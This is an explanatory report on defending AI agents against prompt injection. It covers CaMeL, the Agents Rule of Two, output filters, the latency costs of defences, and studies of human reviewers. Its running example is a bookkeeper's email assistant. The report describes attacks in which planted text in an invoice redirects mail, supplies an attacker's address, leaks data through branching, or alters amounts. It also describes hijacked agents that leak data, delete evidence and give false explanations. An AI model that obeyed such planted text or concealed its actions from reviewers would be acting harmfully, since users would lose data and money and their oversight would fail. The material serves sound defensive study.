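CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, adds to the dual-model pattern a plan written as a program and tags that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a list of the invoices due this week to be emailed to her accountant, whose address is in the accountant's last message.

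1. Plan. The privileged model reads only her request. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each, keeps those due this week, finds the accountant's address and sends her the list.
2. Read. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the emails and passes each one to the quarantined model. That model may believe the planted instruction to forward all financial mail, but it has no tools. It can only fill in the supplier, amount and date.
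3. Tag. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags, so the list carries the tags of all the invoices. The accountant's address carries the tag of the email it came from.
4. Check. Before sending, the interpreter gives the tool call and its tags to a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy lets company data go only to addresses that the user typed or that are in the company's address book. It refuses this call, because the address came from an email.
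5. Finish. The bookkeeper adds the address to her request or approves the email herself.

The attempt to forward her financial mail fails at step 2 because the plan did not include forwarding. The check at step 4 stops a different attack, in which a message that appears to be from the accountant supplies the attacker's address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a similar email task to show that an address extracted from an untrusted message keeps its untrusted label.

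Programmers prevent SQL injection in much the same way, by fixing the structure of a database command before inserting the user's text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within the design's scope succeeded.

### Where CaMeL can leak

Information can leak through the choice of which step to run. Suppose the plan tells the assistant to email a supplier only if the company's bank balance is above a certain amount. The email may contain nothing private, but the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving it. Tags that follow data from one value to the next can miss this kind of leak.

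*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a simplified system with CaMeL-style tags and finds that an injected answer can make the system take a different branch depending on a private value, which reveals one bit to an observer. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies and that retrying failed plans can reveal information. Such leaks probably reveal far less data per attempt than forwarding a mailbox would.

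CaMeL also depends on correct tags. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if the bookkeeper pastes a stranger's text into her request, the privileged model reads the stranger's instructions as hers.

A further limit is that CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time while the plan is running. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan beforehand. It turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as

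**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here **AG** means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The rule bans any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. CaMeLoT can therefore reject an unsafe plan before any tool runs. It also rejects some safe plans, because it treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times.

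### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a rule of thumb that needs no special software, and introduces it with a mailbox assistant much like the bookkeeper's. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises the rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
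- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a job requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The bookkeeper's assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted input, and can send, forward or delete mail. If it lost the ability to send, forward or delete mail, it could still list invoices. Limiting it to mail from colleagues would remove most of the untrusted input, though a colleague might forward a stranger's message. Without access to private data, it couldn't read the mailbox at all.

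Conffab's diagram goes too far in labelling any two properties "Safe". An assistant that can only read could still show the bookkeeper a false bank account number, and one with no private data could still publish an attacker's text. Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. In EchoLeak, Copilot seemed only to be answering a question, but displaying the answer sent data to an outside server.

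### Filtering the output

Data can leave through an answer, so software can check answers as well as tool calls. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested this. The researchers are from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They put three secrets, including a login token, in the operator's instructions to an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. An attacking program wrote directly to the assistant ten times per round, for up to 500 rounds, and revised its messages based on the replies.

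Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Five individual defences, including an input filter and an instruction hierarchy, eventually failed and allowed near-complete disclosure, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. The only two configurations that never leaked were an output filter alone and all the defences combined, including that filter. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on these two, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

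The result of zero leaks mainly confirms that the filter's code worked, because the filter should block anything that the scoring would count as a leak. The filter, which runs in ordinary application code, blocks any reply that contains text from the operator's instructions, and the scoring checks for the secrets, the assistant's name and long phrases from the same instructions. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded.

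With the other defences combined but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so none contained a complete secret in its original form. The claim that "only the output filter held" is true by the paper's definition of a leak, which includes fragments of the instructions.

An output filter needs a list of what to block. A company can list its passwords and access tokens, but it can't list every harmful action. For example, forwarding the March invoices is correct if they go to the accountant and theft if they go to a stranger, even though the text is the same. For login tokens, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of keeping them out of the prompt and letting separate software use them, so that the model can't disclose them.

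### What an attacker can still do

Some attacks need only permitted actions. If the bookkeeper has authorised the assistant to forward invoices to her accountant, planted text may make it send the wrong ones or leave some out. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They removed two such cases from AgentDojo, in which planted text steers a travel agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it without an injection. That is reasonable for a hotel listing, but the sender of one invoice doesn't control the others in the mailbox.

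Other attacks corrupt the content without changing the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's calendar to the user's boss. A fixed plan guarantees that the email goes to the boss, but text planted in a calendar entry can change what it says. Similarly, CaMeL would let the poisoned invoice put a false amount or account number in the bookkeeper's list, and she might pay it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that affect only text.

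The hardest cases, as with detectors, are requests where outside text determines the action, such as completing a to-do list that arrives by email. A plan written before the agent opens the list can't include the items on it. Progent can add permissions after the list is read, but a malicious item also appears to justify new permissions, so whoever approves them must decide whether to allow them.

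*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that both defences and benchmarks largely neglect tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent finds. Most benchmarks put the whole task in the user's request, so a defence that ignores outside text loses little utility on them. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of the neglected tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined trustworthy protection, high utility and speed. Defences that restricted actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

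### Use in products by late 2026

By 2025, commercial products already had simple external limits, including the two in Copilot that EchoLeak bypassed. Text in the input can't override a rule enforced outside the model, but the rule protects only the routes its designers thought to cover.

Microsoft's FIDES relies on labels that record where data came from and how confidential it is. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version that treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label could remove the protection.

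OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, and that they need to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Like Meta's rule, this is advice, and neither document shows how many companies follow its recommendations.

CaMeL is harder to adopt than a set of permissions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that it requires its own interpreter and a restricted form of Python in which the agent can't define functions. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), it was also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues ran it with LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands, which are widely available kits for building or running agents, but only on simulated tasks.

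*Conflux* (2026) lists several newer systems that check tool calls or plans, including PACT, FORGE and PACE. It is unclear how many companies use any of these systems, or CaMeL itself, for live work. In the meantime, the bookkeeper's employer can give her assistant read-only access by default and allow forwarding only to a short list of approved addresses.

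## How much delay and computation do automated defences add?

Small detectors and fixed rules add milliseconds to steps that already take seconds, so users are unlikely to notice the delay. Defences that call another language model at every step can double or triple a task's running time, and the slowest in one recent comparison took about 14 times as long as an undefended agent. A few defences make runs shorter, sometimes because the agent stops before finishing the task.

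### Where the delay comes from

If a check has to finish before the agent's next step, it adds its full running time. If it runs at every step, it adds that time at every step. For a task of *n* steps, the total time is

*T* = *T*₀ + *s* + *nd*

Here *T*₀ is the time without the defence, *s* is any one-off delay, such as the time a model takes to write a set of rules, and *d* is the delay per step. When the agent must wait for a check lasting *c* seconds, *d* = *c*. When the check runs alongside *w* seconds of other work, *d* = max(0, *c* − *w*), because the agent waits only if the check is still running after that work ends.

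For example, if a task has 30 steps and no one-off delay, a detector that takes 50 milliseconds per step adds 1.5 seconds, and a model-based check that takes 3 seconds per step adds 90 seconds. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a way of enforcing rules in the operating system, puts one model turn at 2–10 seconds, so 30 turns take between one and five minutes. The detector would lengthen that by at most 2.5%, and the model-based check by 30–150%. Human approval fits the same formula, but *c* may be minutes or hours.

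Running a check in parallel with the model works best for input. When the mailbox assistant opens an invoice, the software can send the text to the detector and the model at the same time, then hold the model's next tool call until the detector finishes. A check on the tool call can't start until the model has written the call, so the agent has to wait for the check to finish.

Parallel checks can also slow each other down. *Grounding Probes* (2026) timed two detectors that look for false statements in a model's answers. When they ran at the same time on separate GPUs in the same machine, they took 1.33 times as long as the slower one was expected to take alone. At that ratio, an 81 ms check and a 198 ms check would take about 263 ms in parallel, compared with 279 ms one after the other.

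### Timings for single checks

The fastest detectors don't use a language model. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes one that turns words into numbers and applies a simple classifier. On a laptop with no GPU, it averaged 0.90–2.89 ms for emails of 100–500 words and took under 10 ms for 2,000 words.

*DeepContext* (2026) compared the average time detectors took per conversation turn. The 86-million-parameter version of PromptGuard 2 took 4 ms, and the paper's own detector took 19 ms. Two guard models with 8 billion parameters took 64 and 125 ms. Microsoft's Prompt Shield took 77 ms and Amazon's equivalent took 235 ms, but both run in the cloud, so their times include some network delay.

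Hardware and software affect these figures, as does the model's size. In *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a detector with 184 million parameters took 11.6 ms per prompt, while Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion, took 387.4 ms on the same consumer GPU. That is three to six times as long as models of the same size took in *DeepContext*, so operators should time a detector on their own machines.

A guard model takes longer when it reasons before it decides. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes out the case that a prompt is safe and the case that it is unsafe, then weighs them. It took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard that gave its verdict directly. Over 30 steps, the reasoning guard would add about 20 seconds and the direct one about two.

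Rules in ordinary software are faster still. According to *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), checking signatures and permissions on a local tool call takes less than 1 ms in total, and a language model check adds another 150–500 ms. *ActPlane* slowed complete workloads by 1.9–8.4%, although its tests covered only runs that triggered no rule.

However, a fast policy check can become slow when it calls another tool. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a policy check took 0.04 ms on its own and about 2.4 seconds when it also called Presidio, a tool that finds personal data. The 2.4-second figure is preliminary. Adding a second scanner to Presidio lowered the average to 1.9 seconds, which makes no sense unless start-up effects distorted the measurements. But even a much smaller delay from Presidio would far exceed the time for the check itself.

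Guards that read a model's finished answer take longer to detect jailbreaks than guards that read the prompt, mostly because they have to wait for the model to finish writing. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), guards that read the prompt took 0.3–0.4 seconds, while guards that read the finished answer took up to 8.8 seconds with one model and over 334 seconds with another. For a harmless request, the model has to write the answer anyway, so the total time changes little, but the user can't start reading until the answer is complete and checked.

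### When a defence makes a run shorter

The formula assumes that a defence leaves the number and length of the agent's steps unchanged, but many defences change them. Wang and colleagues measured the time and tokens used by a GPT-4o-mini agent on their benchmark, which has 200 test cases where the right action depends on what the agent finds. The table shows the time and tokens used with each defence as a percentage of those used by the undefended agent.

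| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text-level defences | 94–105% | 97–107% | 94–108% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| Tool Filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |

Text-level defences, such as delimiters and sandwiching, only add or rearrange text. Their times are so close to 100% that the differences are probably random variation. MELON takes about twice as long, as its design would suggest, because it runs the agent's model twice. Task Shield uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and the agent waits for each verdict.

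Tool Filter uses a model to choose the tools that a task needs and removes the others before the agent starts. This saves computation because the agent has fewer tool descriptions to read. But if the filter removes a tool that the task needs, the agent may stop early, and the run will look fast only because the task failed.

Wang and colleagues attribute the short times of both Tool Filter and Progent to early refusal. The agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks with Progent, which supports this explanation. However, a run that stops early should use fewer tokens, and Progent's runs used slightly more than the undefended agent's, so something else may have contributed to the shorter time.

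A defence can also shorten a run usefully, by stopping the agent from carrying out the attacker's task. Dividing the average running time by the share of tasks completed helps to distinguish this saving from time saved by abandoning the user's task. He and colleagues tested PIGuard on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. It cut the average run from 11.5 seconds to 6.7, but also cut the share of users' tasks completed from 33% to 11%. The agent therefore spent about 35 seconds per completed task without PIGuard and about 61 seconds with it.

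### Why Progent looked cheap in one study and costly in another

In the June 2026 test by Narisetty and colleagues, runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls as undefended runs. This doesn't directly contradict the 79% figure, because that study measured seconds, and a call that returns a short rule takes less time than one that writes a long answer. Still, 15 times as many calls would be hard to fit into less time than the original run.

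Part of the explanation is who writes the rules. Shi and colleagues describe several ways to run Progent:

- People write fixed rules in advance, which requires no extra model calls.
- A model writes rules from the user's request and never changes them, which takes one extra call per task.
- A model also updates the rules as the agent works. After each tool call, one model call decides whether an update might be needed, and if so a second call writes it.

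Narisetty and colleagues used the version of Progent that updates its rules, and they attribute the extra calls to writing and updating those rules. Wang and colleagues don't say which version they tested. They describe Progent as requiring users to write the rules, but their survey's table of overheads also lists an extra language model for it. Their token figures suggest that this model was used little. Progent added only about 180 input tokens per task, which is hardly enough to describe the 9 to 30 tools available in each part of the benchmark, though shorter runs could have offset some of the added tokens.

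Model-written rules can't account for the whole factor of 15. Without Progent, an agent that makes *m* tool calls, one at a time, needs *m* + 1 model calls, including one for the final answer. Progent adds one model call at the start and at most two after each tool call, for a total of at most 3*m* + 2. This is always less than three times the number needed without Progent.

The rest of the increase probably came from longer runs. When Progent blocks a tool call, it tells the agent to try other tools or arguments, and a weak model may keep trying. If an undefended run has four tool calls, it has five model calls. Fifteen times as many is 75 model calls, or about 24 tool calls at three model calls per step. The agent in this test ran on a small model, and Narisetty and colleagues had dropped the travel tasks because those tasks sent it into very long loops. Retries after badly formed rules,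 or several tool calls in a single turn, could also have raised the number of model calls.

An operator can expect almost no delay from Progent with fixed rules, and up to about three times as many model calls with updated rules if the agent otherwise behaves the same. A blocked agent that keeps retrying can use far more computation, so a limit on the number of steps is sensible.

### What AttriGuard costs in tokens

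AttriGuard, developed by He and colleagues, checks what caused each tool call. It rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands in it, runs the agent's model again on the new version, and blocks the original call if the model no longer makes a similar one. The replay runs in parallel, but the software must still prepare the rewritten text and compare the results. Under attack, AttriGuard raised the average task time from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama 3.3 and from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini.

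On Llama, AttriGuard roughly doubled the agent's token use, from 22,770 input tokens per task to 45,419 and from 467 output tokens to 965. On Gemini, input rose by only 7% and output fell slightly. He and colleagues explain that the undefended Gemini agent often followed the planted instructions and used extra tokens on the attacker's task, which made the baseline unusually high. Most real tasks involve no attack, so an operator should plan for token use to about double on either model. These counts exclude tokens used by AttriGuard's smaller helper model.

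### The defences compared

The figures below come from He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. Time and tokens are averages under one static attack, and utility comes from separate runs without an attack. The token and utility columns are for Llama 3.3 because the attack distorted Gemini's token baseline. IPIGuard plans the order of tool calls in advance but lets the agent use reading tools freely.

The times include any helper models, but the token counts cover only the agent's own model. PromptArmor uses a second model to do the filtering, so its lower token count doesn't mean that it needs less computation. The utility percentages are consistent with a set of 92 tasks, so a loss of 3.3 percentage points is three tasks and could be due to chance.

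| Defence | Added time, Gemini | Added time, Llama | Added input tokens, Llama | Utility lost, Llama (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | −4.8 s | −2.5 s | 4% | 22.8 |
| PromptGuard | −1.4 s | −1.2 s | 5% | 14.1 |
| Spotlighting | 1.1 s | 0.5 s | 5% | −6.5 (a gain) |
| DataSentinel | 14.3 s | 3.2 s | −3% | 6.5 |
| PromptArmor | 9.6 s | 3.5 s | −16% | 3.3 |
| Sandwiching | 2.6 s | 10.0 s | 79% | 3.3 |
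| MELON | 5.1 s | 15.2 s | 84% | 5.4 |
| AttriGuard | 20.9 s | 27.0 s | 99% | 5.4 |
| IPIGuard | 91.4 s | 37.3 s | 225% | 2.2 |
| CaMeL | 154.0 s | 91.2 s | 294% | 22.8 |

The amount of computation CaMeL adds varies widely between tests. Its developers reported 2.8 times the input tokens of an undefended agent, while He and colleagues found 3.9 times on Llama and 10.6 times on Gemini. If the bookkeeper is waiting for her list of invoices, an extra minute and a half or more is a nuisance, though homomorphic encryption would add far more. In an overnight job the delay would hardly matter, but the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete would still be unfinished in the morning.

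## Do human reviewers catch attacks?

Human reviewers stop some attacks, but they miss most when one harmful request arrives among many routine ones. In a test with 1,053 people, only 143 refused a clearly dangerous command. People do better when they have few items to check, or when something has just visibly gone wrong.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant needs her approval before it forwards any mail. It opens the poisoned invoice while listing the week's bills, and she sees a prompt to approve forwarding 14 messages. To stop the attack, she has to notice that she didn't ask for this, judge what forwarding the messages would do, and refuse in time. An error at any step lets the attack through. If she got each step right 80% of the time, she would stop about 51% of attacks, since 0.8³ = 0.512.

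A user who reviews a model's actions has one advantage over a detector because she knows what she asked for. She can catch an attack by spotting an action she doesn't want, even if she doesn't recognise the prompt injection behind it. This advantage shrinks when the attacker's request differs from hers only in a detail such as the address.

How long a user has to catch an attack depends on the product. Some software pauses an action until the user approves or rejects it. Other agents keep working while the user watches, so the user has to interrupt before the harmful action runs.

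### Why people miss things

People pay less attention to a warning or request the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Approval fatigue is habituation in people who must approve many actions, most of them harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

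Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who checked an agent's first few results, found them correct and trusted the rest. This is a reasonable way to judge an agent's competence but a poor way to catch an injection, because an agent that has handled 30 emails correctly can still open a malicious one next.

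Reviewers may learn little from the request itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a request to send invoices to an accounts office sounds normal even if an attacker runs that office.

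The reviewer usually can't see what prompted an action. A request to forward mail looks the same whether it came from the bookkeeper's instructions or a line in an invoice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 13 of 22 people overseeing a web-browsing agent had to guess why it made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. An explanation from the model would not fully solve this, since a hijacked model can give a false one.

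### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the most direct test of people approving an agent's actions. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for permission before it runs commands, and in auto mode an automated reviewer decides instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

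The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the automated reviewer allowed. The other cells in the table were calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
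|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the model and a person approved it, they would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse on the commands that the model missed. They blocked six of those 116 (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the model caught (14.6%). If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so a second reviewer adds less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

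This calculation assumes that people would act the same way if a model screened commands first. They might trust the model and look even less closely, or they might look more closely if it sent them only a few doubtful cases. Anthropic's study tested neither arrangement.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who click through quickly may see more prompts, so the late group may have contained more hasty people from the start.

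### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team subscribers. An outside firm recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias. But the post doesn't report how many different commands the study used. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer blocked, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test.

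The testers also had little reason to refuse, because they were not working on their own code. A tester who noticed that a command would wipe a practice machine might have approved it anyway to finish the session. The share who noticed may therefore have been higher than the 13.6% who refused.

It is unclear how much more careful people are when the work is real. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of seven kinds of action.

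The study also used commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, while an attacker can use an injection to trigger an action that looks ordinary, such as forwarding an email. People might do even worse against such an injection than they did here.

### People working with hijacked agents

Li and colleagues came closer to testing injections. They gave each of 303 participants three tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection. In one, hidden text in a résumé changed the ranking of job candidates, and in another, an email made the agent leak information and delete the evidence.

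After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack. The share who noticed something was 20% when every reply carried a reminder, and 25% when an alert interrupted the work after suspicious output.

Most people missed the attack even when an alert pointed to it. The alert helped most where the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because checking whether an email is genuine takes more work.

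Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. It counts 85 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack but gives an overall rate of 14.1%. The rates may be shares of tasks rather than people. The study measured whether participants noticed attacks, and someone who misses a problem in a finished answer might still refuse a plain request to send mail to a stranger.

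Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are easier to fool because they judge the quality of the agent's work and assume it is honest. The experts' rate was 6.8%, compared with 9.6% for other participants, but a gap this small could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that expertise gave no measurable protection.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably request approval for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

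The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If nearly every request is harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve nearly every request. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a*₀ the share of harmless requests that a user approves, and *a*₁ the share of harmful requests that the user approves. The overall approval rate is

*A* = (1 − *h*)*a*₀ + *ha*₁

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the user approves 97% of the harmless ones. Her overall approval rate, *A*, is 96.9% if she refuses every harmful request and 97.0% if she approves them all, so it reveals little about whether she catches attacks. To measure attention, researchers have to plant harmful requests and count how many people refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers.

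Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people read plans more closely than permission prompts, but it doesn't measure how much more closely.

Reviewers who approve a plan also do so too early to catch most indirect injections. The bookkeeper would approve the assistant's plan before the assistant opened the invoice, so the plan would not contain the attacker's instruction. Her approval would protect her only if software then stopped the assistant from departing from the plan, as CaMeL does.

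Users' settings are better evidence that people find the requests tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost any program on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed, so users review no requests in those sessions unless they turn the checks back on.

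Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't necessarily review the agent's actions carefully. An injected instruction may affect only those actions. For example, an agent could copy a password to an outside server and still deliver faultless code.

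Developers were most likely to let through requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), and least likely to let through requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%). This makes injections harder to stop, because planted text often gets in through outside connections, and stolen data gets out through them.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. This could be because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that knowledgeable or diligent developers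 review actions more closely.

### Checking carefully and still missing the problem

Some reviewers do check, but they can still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions and that they could run their own.

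They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that mattered for this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
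| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading the code directly. The largest loss was the 25 cases in which participants did some kind of check but not a relevant one. Many people reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code.

Something similar can happen with an approval box. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they looked at the file named in a request and 25.2% at the command or title. The bookkeeper could confirm that the right invoices are attached without looking at the recipient's address.

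Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is probably the time spent on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower checking works better. Even 5.8 minutes is far longer than people would spend on a permission prompt.

Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The defects were coding errors that nobody had designed to mislead a particular reader.

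### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang and colleagues studied oversight on web pages designed to push visitors into choices they might not want. One page had a box already ticked to share the user's data, and another made optional registration look compulsory. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and signalled approval by letting the recording play or disagreement by skipping ahead.

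The paper says that oversight improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four where everybody avoided the manipulation either way, and a decline in two. The share who avoided the ticked box rose from 33% when people worked alone to 80% when they oversaw the agent, while the share who avoided unnecessary registration fell from 40% to 25%.

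The agent was responsible for some of the avoided manipulations. In an earlier test without human overseers, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks measure human judgement better because the agent left the decision to a person. On average, people avoided the manipulation in those tasks 54% of the time when overseeing the agent and 33% when working alone. These averages are rough because each task had only about 11 people per condition, but they suggest that oversight helped and that nearly half of the manipulations still succeeded.

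Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page. When asked whether they had been aware of any manipulation, participants answered "no" in 66% of responses with the agent and 59% without it.

People often avoided a manipulation they hadn't recognised because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The bookkeeper could stop a hijacked assistant in the same way. But a reviewer who stops an agent at every surprise will also stop legitimate work, and Tang and colleagues don't report how much of it their participants lost.

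### Where people did help

People refused far more bad actions in a study where bad actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. The 34 people who approved or refused each action themselves let through 96 of 238 unwanted actions, refusing about 60%. That is more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to keep checking, and with only 18 decisions they had little time to get into the habit of approving. Real attacks are much rarer, so people would probably catch a smaller share of them in everyday work.

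Human review also worked well on an agent's stored memory. In tests of *VerificAgent* (2025), a system that checks what an agent may remember, 13 of 60 attempts to plant a harmful entry got past two automated checks. Human reviewers then found and removed all 13. The system's own developers ran the tests, and with only 13 cases, the reviewers' true miss rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

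But the result is plausible, because the task suited people. The reviewers read short written rules as a separate job, with no unfinished task waiting on each decision. Reviewing entries also achieves more than answering permission prompts, since removing one poisoned entry protects every later session that would have used it. A reviewer could also find the marketing prompts that Microsoft described by looking for entries that tell the assistant to trust a particular company.

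A recent failure can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though some of the gain may have come from practice. They did about the same amount of checking in both halves, but more of it was relevant in the second.

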